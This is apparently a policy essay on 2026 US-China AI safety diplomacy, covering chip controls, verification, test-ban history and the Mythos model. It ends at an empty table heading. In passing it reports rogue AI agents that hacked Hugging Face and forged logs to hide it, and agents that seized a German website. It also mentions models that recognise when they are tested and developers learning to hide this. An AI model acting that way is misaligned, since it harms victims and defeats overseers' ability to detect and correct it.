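In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues assessed topics by whether joint work on them would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They concluded that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: verification mechanisms (ways of checking claims about an AI system) and shared protocols. Both concern how to do safety work and need not involve handing over a model or its results.

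Matt Sheehan has proposed AI systems that recognize when they are being tested as a topic. It is attractive because testers in both countries face this problem, and solving it would make each side's own evaluations more reliable. It carries some risk, since a developer who knows how testers detect this behavior might learn how to hide it.

At A Coruña, UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, highlighted the unofficial dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. That dialogue could supply a protocol for US and Chinese officials to adopt jointly. Until they have one, "exchange good practice" is probably the most either government can usefully announce.

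#### Misuse by non-state groups

Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to use AI for attacks. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. Xi wanted the two countries to guard against misuse together. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also named AI-aided terrorism as a danger to both countries.

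A duty to prevent misuse after release would be much more demanding for Chinese developers than for American ones. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already copied, while the most capable American models run on their developers' own servers. Beijing might reasonably suspect that such a rule was aimed at its companies, even if it sounded neutral.

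Open-weight models are easier to verify because American testers can download them and check for themselves whether the safeguards work. Chinese testers can't examine closed American models this way, so the two sides would have unequal access.

The governments also need to agree on what "misuse" means. At Geneva in 2024, Washington used the word for something China was doing. The Seoul blueprint had narrower language about keeping AI from helping terrorists and other non-state actors with weapons of mass destruction, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI military blueprint receives support, but China declines*. China rejected the whole blueprint, but this clause may not have been the reason, and American negotiators could offer it again separately.

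#### Human control of nuclear weapons

The promise on nuclear weapons passes three tests but clearly fails the one on visibility, because neither government will let the other inspect its nuclear command system. This failure matters less than it might seem, because each government has strong reasons of its own to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war and would gain little by secretly breaking the promise.

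The larger difficulty is that nuclear powers dislike outside conditions. RSIS reports that in 2025 all the nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. A joint text would therefore have the best chance if it repeated the Lima sentence exactly, because asking for more would reopen the issue that the narrower wording avoided.

### Why promises about weapons software are hard to verify

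The incentives are much less reassuring for military action short of nuclear war. An air defense system that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't, so a commander has a reason to drop the approval requirement, and neither side can easily tell whether the other has done so.

Arms control has relied on things that inspectors can count. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can check launchers against a list. A drone that requires an operator's approval to fire can look exactly like one that does not, because the difference may be a single software setting. Even if inspectors confirmed the setting, an update can change it across a whole fleet within minutes of their visit.

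To judge the software properly, inspectors would also have to see how it picks targets and when it fails. An adversary could use that information to defeat the weapon. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program, could later show that a weapon still ran the version the inspectors had approved. But inspectors would first have to examine that version, and then get access to the weapons, including any their owner had not declared.

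Even perfect access to the software would leave it unclear what a promise of human involvement means in practice. An operator who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is "involved" in each strike but may exercise little judgment. Records of who approved what would help if the other side could trust them, but they would belong to the military that had made the promise.

Governments sometimes sign promises they can't verify. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret biological weapons program. American officials who remember that case have a reason to value a joint text on AI weapons less, and so to make fewer concessions for it.

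Wording is another obstacle. According to Klare and Liang, much of the debate at the August 2024 UN talks on autonomous weapons was about how to define them, and Washington was among the governments opposing overly restrictive language. Neither power later endorsed the A Coruña text, and Beijing has published nothing that matches Bessent's claim about military decisions. Military rivalry is also one reason for American chip controls, so a serious negotiation about AI in weapons would be hard to separate from those controls.

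A more realistic request would be for each military to publish its own rules on when a person must approve the use of force. Anyone could check whether the rules had been published, but not whether soldiers followed them.

### Chip controls and the setting for the talks

The Americans kept chips out of the discussion in September. Stanciuc reports that Greer said after the New York session that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen them. On 25 September, the day the White House published its fact sheet, Greer called the most advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said the negotiations were not really covering them, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026).

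The exclusion probably helped the two governments produce matching announcements so quickly, because they didn't have to settle the hardest dispute first. But it also meant Beijing got nothing on the subject it cared about most, so it has less reason to offer Washington more than a dialogue and a channel.

The United States is firmer on export controls in AI talks than it has been in trade talks. In the Busan deal, Washington suspended an export control, its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended its October controls on rare earths. American negotiators have thus bargained over export controls when China could withhold something of comparable importance.

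On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls with an interim final rule that puts more scrutiny on chip sales to outside companies' data centers abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the computing power of chips they may not buy. It took effect immediately, requires overseas data centers serving companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, and adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

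The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, diplomacy was already influencing chip enforcement, even though chips were not on the agenda for the AI talks. Chinese officials would also have noticed that Bessent, their main American counterpart on AI, was arguing for tougher enforcement.

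The same day, Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning criticized "closed and exclusive" circles in AI when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She added that the two governments remained in touch about the presidents' meeting (China News Service, 2026). The report appeared in the early hours, Washington time, so her remarks were probably not a response to the chip rule.

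The summit went ahead despite the new rule. There is no evidence that the rule prevented a joint text on AI, which nobody had expected. Its effect on the expert exchange planned for November is harder to judge. Chinese officials who were already unsure about sharing information on their models had a new reason to wait, but scheduling could equally explain the lack of any announcement. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might begin with farm trade because it was easier than AI or chips and could build trust.

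Chip controls may be harder to keep separate from the AI talks early in 2027. In September, the presidents endorsed extending the Kuala Lumpur trade results, which include the suspension of the affiliates rule, but the extended truce runs only until 10 January. Bessent and He Lifeng will therefore probably have to negotiate over export controls again within weeks of the Miami summit, in the same channel that handles AI.

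## How a capability discovery changes what each side will sign

A capability discovery, meaning new knowledge of what a technology or a rival can do, can make both governments want to talk. It can also make a subject unsuitable for a joint text a few months after talks begin, either by undermining the text's factual basis or by giving one side a lead it would rather protect than bargain over. Nuclear negotiators faced most of these effects between 1958 and 1963, and their experience helps in judging how the AI models of 2026 affected the talks between Washington and Beijing.

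### A joint report and the data that undid it

In the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted a monitoring system before any ban, while Moscow at first wanted the reverse. In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists study how to detect violations, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Soviet officials thought the technical talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant to use them to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

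The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its hardest problem was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The only method the experts accepted relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. Several stations have to pick out that first movement from the background noise, so identifying smaller explosions takes a denser network. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier test of September 1957.

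| Estimate | Network | Underground explosions it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal, 1958 | 100–110 posts, plus existing earthquake stations | Enough to monitor a ban, in the Soviet view |
| American study, 1958 | About 650 stations | 90% of those of 1 kiloton or more |
| British compromise, 1958 | 160–170 posts on land, plus 10 ships | 90% of those of 5 kilotons or more |
| American reassessment, January 1959 | The British network | 90% only from about 20 kilotons |

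The experts recommended a network based on the British compromise. Their joint report called it "technically feasible" to set up "a workable and effective control system" (quoted in Barth, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). Even this network would leave 20 events unidentified each year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The experts could agree partly because they left open the most contentious question, which was how to decide when a suspicious event would be inspected on site. The Western experts wanted every such event inspected, while the Soviet experts wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

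Political negotiations opened on 31 October. That month the United States had carried out a new test series, Hardtack II, which included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the new data implied there might be ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion as the experts had assumed, and that the first movement was harder to read. The agreed network would therefore work only down to about 20 kilotons instead of five, and restoring the lower threshold would take far more posts.

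American motives for raising the problem were mixed. On 6 and 7 January a panel of scientists met to look for ways to improve the network "without increasing the number of manned control posts", according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. They later recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, so at least some American scientists were trying to rescue the agreed system. But the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a more tactical argument, made at the meeting where senior officials heard about the new data. The argument was that if the talks had to fail, failing over controls rather than over the link to wider disarmament would leave the United States in a "far better public relations position".

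A second discovery was purely theoretical. Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a bomb exploded inside a large enough underground cavity would not permanently deform the surrounding rock. The seismic signal might then shrink by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton explosion. The American panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Either figure was awkward for the negotiators because the theory described a way to cheat. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get around it.

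By then the joint report had become an obstacle. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the Hardtack data, saying the Americans had not used the exact seismometers specified in 1958. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, treated the report as a binding legal document and told the Americans that the Bible might have many interpretations, but the report did not. The Soviets had little reason to reopen a text that American experts had accepted. If each side had published its own estimate in August 1958, the Americans could have revised theirs on their own, though the diplomats would have had no common starting point.

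### How the same data produced separate statements

In November 1959 the Soviets agreed to another round of technical talks, known as Technical Working Group 2. According to Barth, the scientists disagreed about instruments, theory and which measurements to trust. One of their disputes concerned the relation between an explosion's yield, *Y*, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude, *M*:

- The Americans used *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*.
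- The Soviets left out data for the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes, and preferred *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this gap of half a magnitude greatly changed how many earthquakes could hide a test. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviets at 3,000. At 20 kilotons the two formulas differ by only about a tenth of a magnitude, so the scientists disagreed mainly about the small explosions, which a complete ban would have to cover.

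Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The data were thin enough to support two readings, and each delegation arrived at the one its government needed. At least some of the scientists may have been arguing in good faith. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of arms control, helped present the cavity theory, and the records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

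The group could not agree on a joint statement, so it issued a report on its proceedings with four annexes. One listed agreed recommendations for improving the system, and the other three gave the Soviet, British and American views. In about sixteen months, the scientists had gone from the equivalent of a joint communiqué to the equivalent of separate announcements that matched on one narrow point.

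The American estimates turned out to be badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the true number was approximately zero. A discovery can break up a shared text even if it is wrong, as long as one side finds it credible at the time.

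The diplomats tried to recover by changing which tests the ban would cover. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviets accepted that threshold, but without a quota of inspections and with a moratorium on smaller tests. The two sides never agreed on inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

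Tests in the air were much easier to detect. According to a CIA article on the 1958 report, ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometers apart could use radioactive debris to detect one-kiloton explosions at altitudes of up to 10 kilometers. The treaty therefore covered the places where the new data had changed little.

### Cuba and the hotline

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. This was also a capability discovery, and it brought the two countries close to war for two weeks. Messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to transmit and translate. At the end of the crisis, Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio to save time.

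Less than eight months later, on 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in Geneva that set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". Tsarapkin, who had received Wadsworth's bad news in 1959, signed for the Soviet Union. The memorandum was short and had a technical annex that specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters.

Leaders on both sides had experienced the danger of slow communication, whereas the threat in 1959 was a hypothetical violation described by one side's scientists. The subject was also narrow, so the two governments did not have to agree on who had caused the crisis or on anything else in their relationship. Neither needed inspectors, because each could test the line by sending a message.

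It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but the events of 1963 help a little. Barth credits the Cuban crisis with pushing the US and the Soviet Union to work harder on arms control in general, but they still could not agree on underground tests because they disagreed about inspection. Fear was evidently not enough to resolve that disagreement. It probably did matter for the hotline, since people had suggested one before the crisis and the governments had not built it.

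A shared scare may make a joint text more likely, mainly on subjects that need no inspection. But two cases from one rivalry are weak evidence for this, and the United States and the Soviet Union had more practice signing joint texts than the United States and China have had recently.

### What became known about AI in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security experts. Most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, so the company could not publish the details. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that by May, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades.

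In the summer, the evidence began to include real incidents caused by AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps). In late August, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and forged logs to hide it (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). On 4 September, Reuters revealed that another group of agents had taken over a German website in the spring. They ran there for two months before two outside researchers noticed (The Next Web, *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*).

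| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | What officials said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access | |
| 24 April | | A US Treasury official says AI will be on the agenda in Beijing |
| 7 May | | China's Foreign Ministry has "no information" on reported plans for AI talks |
| 14–19 May | | Bessent announces a "protocol" on AI; Beijing confirms a dialogue |
| About the end of August | OpenAI and researchers describe the Hugging Face attack | China's internet regulator warns of "extreme AI loss of control risks" |
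| 4 September | Reuters reports the takeover of the German website | A source describes a US proposal that AI labs "police themselves" and share information |
| 20 September | | Bessent proposes an alert system for AI incidents |

Before April, officials in both capitals were much less receptive to AI talks. At the Geneva talks of 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, four participants said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan said in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration showed little interest during its first year in reviving the dialogue.

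Chinese officials first regarded Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. By August, officials in Beijing were considering a list of countermeasures, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xis visit*.

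### Did officials give this as their reason for talking?

No senior official on either side seems to have said publicly that Mythos was the reason for the talks. Most evidence for the connection comes from analysts, reporters and unnamed sources.

Bessent gave several other reasons. In May the Treasury secretary wanted to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead in AI. The reporter, not Bessent, mentions Mythos as background to the talks in the Reuters report carried by The Daily Signal. In September, Bessent spoke of "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", in a statement quoted in *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Four days later, after the New York session, he said the two leading AI powers needed to be more open with each other, as with "any cross-border activity",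 according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). By November his reason was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", ChinaTechNews.com reported.

Bessent did bring up Mythos before Congress in mid-September, but he presented it as part of a race. In *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, Revell (2026) reports that the secretary called Mythos a step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and urged developing more American open-source models.

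The Chinese government's public statements were even vaguer. In July the Foreign Ministry called AI a major challenge for the international community and promised to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The more specific claims came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said in August that officials in Beijing feared someone could turn Mythos against China's economy, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*.

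Actions are somewhat better evidence than these statements. At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a Chinese think tank representative pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which retells a New York Times report. If they were right, the Chinese government took the model seriously, whatever its spokespeople said.

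The timing is also consistent with Lee's judgment that Mythos was "at least partly" behind the momentum before the Beijing summit. The Treasury put AI on the summit agenda within weeks of the Mythos announcement, after the administration had shown little interest for more than a year. Lee's judgment seems about right, though it is not the governments' own explanation.

### Other explanations for the change

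The most obvious rival explanation is the trade truce from the October 2025 Busan meeting, which both governments took care to protect. In July 2026 The Standard reported that Washington had held off on blacklisting the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms to avoid raising tensions. Without that restraint, the AI talks might well never have begun. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, wrote in DigiChina's forum that the central purpose of the Beijing summit was to reaffirm the promise not to escalate.

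But the truce was already the main topic at Busan, months before Mythos, and only the Chinese text from that meeting mentioned cooperation on AI. This suggests that the new models changed the American position more than the Chinese one, at least on whether to talk. Beijing's later anxiety seems to have affected what it wanted to talk about.

The summit calendar explains the timing of the talks well. Chen's sources said Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that they considered the AI talks a major result for the September summit. The New York session took place just days before Xi arrived. The calendar explains less well why the two sides chose AI. The White House left the dialogue out of its fact sheet in May, which is odd if officials had taken up AI mainly to have something to announce.

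ABC News reported that public pressure for regulation built up in September, when one Anthropic researcher resigned in protest, another warned of human extinction, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would slow development. The pressure may have made an announcement on AI more attractive that month, but it came too late to explain the May agreement.

Neither government wanted to be seen giving in to such pressure. Curi and Caputo reported that the Trump administration flatly rejected the companies' calls to slow down, and that the Chinese Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering". In early September, Chen reported, China also signed the Carolina Principles, a text that discourages new AI-specific rules and that Washington had promoted among the G20 group of large economies. Like the New Delhi declaration of February, it is a general AI text that both governments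 could accept in 2026. Since the two governments began by agreeing not to regulate, they were probably not responding mainly to demands for regulation.

Pressure from banks is harder to separate from the discovery. Bessent had warned the banks that attackers could use AI against them at scale, and Mythos was a large part of the reason for concern. The model probably changed policy partly by alarming the financial sector, and that alarm may help explain why the Treasury took the lead.

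### A lead that one side wants to keep

Mythos was an American model, and Washington's interest in keeping its lead made a detailed agreement harder. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, ChinaTechNews.com reported. American negotiators could still sign a joint text, but these remarks make it unlikely that they would sign one that slowed American companies.

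How long the lead will last also matters. In May, Geopolitechs collected estimates that put the best Chinese models six to twelve months behind Mythos, or seven or eight months behind the American frontier in general. Some Chinese observers it quoted believe that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on restrictions when the lead is large. Bessent said nearly the reverse in May, that China was willing to talk because America was ahead. Both accounts can be true if the lead was large enough to worry Beijing but Washington worried that it would not last.

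If the US lead in AI is short, Washington has reasons to want some arrangement that includes China. If Washington reviews American models before release but Beijing doesn't review Chinese ones, Chinese developers catch up faster. And unless Beijing also keeps dangerous models from terrorists, they can use Chinese models. According to Geopolitechs, Washington might also want mutual limits on using AI for cyberattacks, loosely modeled on the 2015 US-China cyber understanding.

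To Beijing, the same proposals can look like an attempt to keep China in second place. In late August the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that American "control" meant making China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. Some Americans do want the talks to restrict China. Former Biden administration official Chris McGuire has argued for agreements that would place "some constraints" on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes his position and argues against it.

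The two governments therefore want different things from a discovery that worries them both. Beijing wants protection from Mythos, and perhaps access to it. Washington wants to keep China from getting the model and stop others from copying it. As a possible bargain, Triolo suggested extending a "protective umbrella" to China for defensive uses, for example by helping it repair critical systems. That might be easier to sign than limits on either side's models, but American officials would have to accept the risk that information about a flaw can also help an attacker. Their alarm at the request in Singapore suggests that they were not ready to accept that risk in the spring.

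### Which precedent the AI talks resemble

The effect of a capability discovery depends on what the two governments try to write down. A joint text that defined dangerous models by a test score could run into the same problem as the five-kiloton threshold. A new model, or a new way of hiding what a model can do, could make the score meaningless within months, and the side that preferred the old number would have a signed text to defend. Triolo expected the first round to attempt basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. The September announcements contain no such definition, which made them less useful but also less likely to be undermined by the next discovery.

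Inspection would also raise fears of American spying, as it did among Soviet officials in 1959. Geopolitechs reported that some Chinese experts worry that joint tests of AI models could serve as cover for gathering intelligence on Chinese companies. Tests that examine only a model's answers would reveal less about how it works but might not prove much.

The incident channel looks more like the hotline. It is narrow, and the two sides could open it without inspections or agreement on how capable either side's models are. But unlike the hotline, it does not address a danger that leaders in both countries have felt. The known attacks by rogue agents hit an American company and a German website. According to The Next Web, American delegates at a recent meeting warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet, to protect them from AI.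 One person familiar with those talks thought the Chinese leadership was "overly confident" in the firewall.

An incident that hurt both countries would probably make a jointly signed text on the channel more likely. Another powerful model that only one country holds might lead the negotiators to resume talks sooner, but it would also give that country more to protect.

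## What senior officials have said in public, and how far it binds them

Before any round of AI talks, presidents and ministers will have said publicly what they want and what they reject. Forecasters can easily collect these statements and read too much into them. Two theories from political science explain how a public position might limit a joint text. The 1985 Geneva summit is a useful check on both, because most public signals beforehand suggested there would be no joint statement, yet the summit produced one.

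### Audience costs and two-level games

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a government in a crisis can convince a rival it will fight, even though any government can bluff, because a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats looks weak or incompetent at home. Fearon called this damage an audience cost, and in the model it grows as the crisis goes on. If it grows at a rate *a*, the audience cost of retreating after time *t* is *a* × *t*. Once that exceeds what the leader expects to lose by fighting, retreat is the worse choice and the leader is committed to fighting. Fearon expected *a* to be higher in democracies, which would make their threats easier to believe.

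Refusing to sign a sentence about AI is very different from threatening war, but the same reasoning applies to some extent. An official who has publicly rejected global AI rules would suffer some political damage by signing a joint text that endorses them, because critics could quote the two side by side. A separate announcement avoids this, since its drafters can leave the subject out. But a leader who wants others to believe a promise has a reason to prefer a joint text, because breaking a joint promise would be more embarrassing.

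Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with the other government and must also win acceptance for the result at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that one side would accept at home its "win-set". Acceptance can take the form of a vote in a legislature, or just the consent of a ministry or an industry whose cooperation the deal requires. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Public statements can shrink a win-set. Officials sometimes do this deliberately, because a negotiator who can credibly point to opposition at home may get better terms, but they risk leaving no overlap.

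Putnam also noted that both sides have to accept the same agreement, so neither can amend it at home without reopening the talks. In a joint communiqué this applies to every sentence, so the whole text has to be acceptable to both governments. With separate announcements, the American text only has to be acceptable in Washington and the Chinese text in Beijing, provided that neither government feels obliged to deny the other's account. Separate announcements are therefore possible whenever a joint text is, and often when it isn't. If the theory is right, the two announcements should match on the points that both governments can accept. The announcements of September 2026 fit this well, since they matched on the dialogue and the incident channel but not on the name of the technology.

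Both theories have serious critics. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid clear threats to keep their options open, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs decided them. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz found that Americans do disapprove of a president who makes a threat and backs down, but Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty shrinks if the president cites new information, which in AI arrives every few weeks.

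Xi does not face voters, which further complicates judging how far public statements bind leaders. Jessica Weeks has argued that elites can punish some authoritarian leaders for backing down, and Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that Beijing can signal resolve by allowing nationalist protests it could have stopped. Neither mechanism seems likely to apply to the wording of an AI text, because few people in either country would notice it. Putnam's theory is hard to apply because nobody can observe a win-set, the range of agreements that would win domestic approval, in advance. Analysts can easily infer the win-set from the result and then use it to explain the same result.

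### What American officials have said

In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In the same remarks, he called existential risk an "ideological fixation" (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). Axios (2025) inferred that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

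That may still be right about global agreements. But a year later American officials proposed to China an alert system for AI disasters. The speech had not ruled this out, because a system between two governments involves no international body.

Kratsios used a shorter version in New Delhi on 20 February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The United States later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so his statement did not amount to a refusal to sign it.

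Trump's position shifted several times in about ten weeks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than two weeks later he approved a channel with Xi for serious AI incidents but expressed reluctance to add guardrails. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

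Reports differ on whether Trump rejected "robust" or "globalist" AI regulation in that speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes White House pool reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust". The Turkish news agency Anadolu reports in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) that he opposed every kind of "globalist" regulation, and the headline of Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) is closer to that version.

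The two words would be easy to confuse in a noisy hall. "Robust" would mean the president opposes strict rules of any kind, including American ones, while "globalist" would repeat what Kratsios had said and not rule out a bilateral text. Several outlets reported "robust", but their agreement is weaker evidence if they all relied on the same pool report. Anyone relying on this sentence in a draft should check a recording.

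Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the most favorable to an agreement, though with reservations. In the 10 November speech on testing and human judgment, he said that the need to engage in "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, the Straits Times reported. Ten days later, on CNBC, he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same interview, he said that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported.

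### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

A dispute within the administration over chips also became public in November. On 11 November Curi and Caputo reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over inaction on China. Two days later Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the trade representative and the Pentagon had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. "Commerce has the pen," he added, as quoted in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026).

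Trump's view was unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* cites a Washington Post report that the president told Lutnick three times to pursue tighter chip controls, and that Lutnick resisted for fear of a trade war. But on 16 November, the day the Commerce Department published its new chip rule, Trump told reporters, "I understand both sides of it," and promised to make a decision. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of that rule.

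By 20 November Bessent was playing down the quarrel, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". In the same interview he said, "The proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

The dispute is less useful for forecasting AI talks in general than the headlines suggested. Bessent, who leads the talks, wanted tougher chip controls, while Lutnick, who does not lead them, was more cautious about provoking Beijing. They were not arguing about whether to sign something on AI incidents. But the dispute does show that any text touching on chips would need the consent of the department that writes the export rules. In the November dispute, that department held out for months against four others.

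### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese statements vary less from week to week, and their most consistent theme is the role of the UN. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that China supports the UN as the main channel, but he also called the dialogue "an important pathway towards AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua. Under that position, China could still agree to a bilateral text, but not one presented as the main framework for governing AI worldwide.

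Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further on 23 October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" and to ensure that AI's development remained under human control. He was speaking to two Americans, the columnist Thomas Friedman and John Thornton of the Asia Society, who were in China for a forum on global governance, which may explain his emphasis on global rules. His request conflicts with Kratsios's warning a month earlier that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

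On 17 November the spokesperson, Guo, called the American chip rule economic coercion and a departure from what the two countries had agreed, and promised "necessary measures" in response, The Jerusalem Post reported. In that account, Guo did not threaten the AI dialogue.

In a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, President Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", urged wider use of the technology and offered $20 million for regional cooperation, IANS reported. He stressed safety risks and human control to Trump the same day, according to the Chinese readout. Someone who followed only the speech would have concluded that Xi had little interest in AI safety.

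### Where one sentence would suit both governments

The table compares the two sets of statements by subject.

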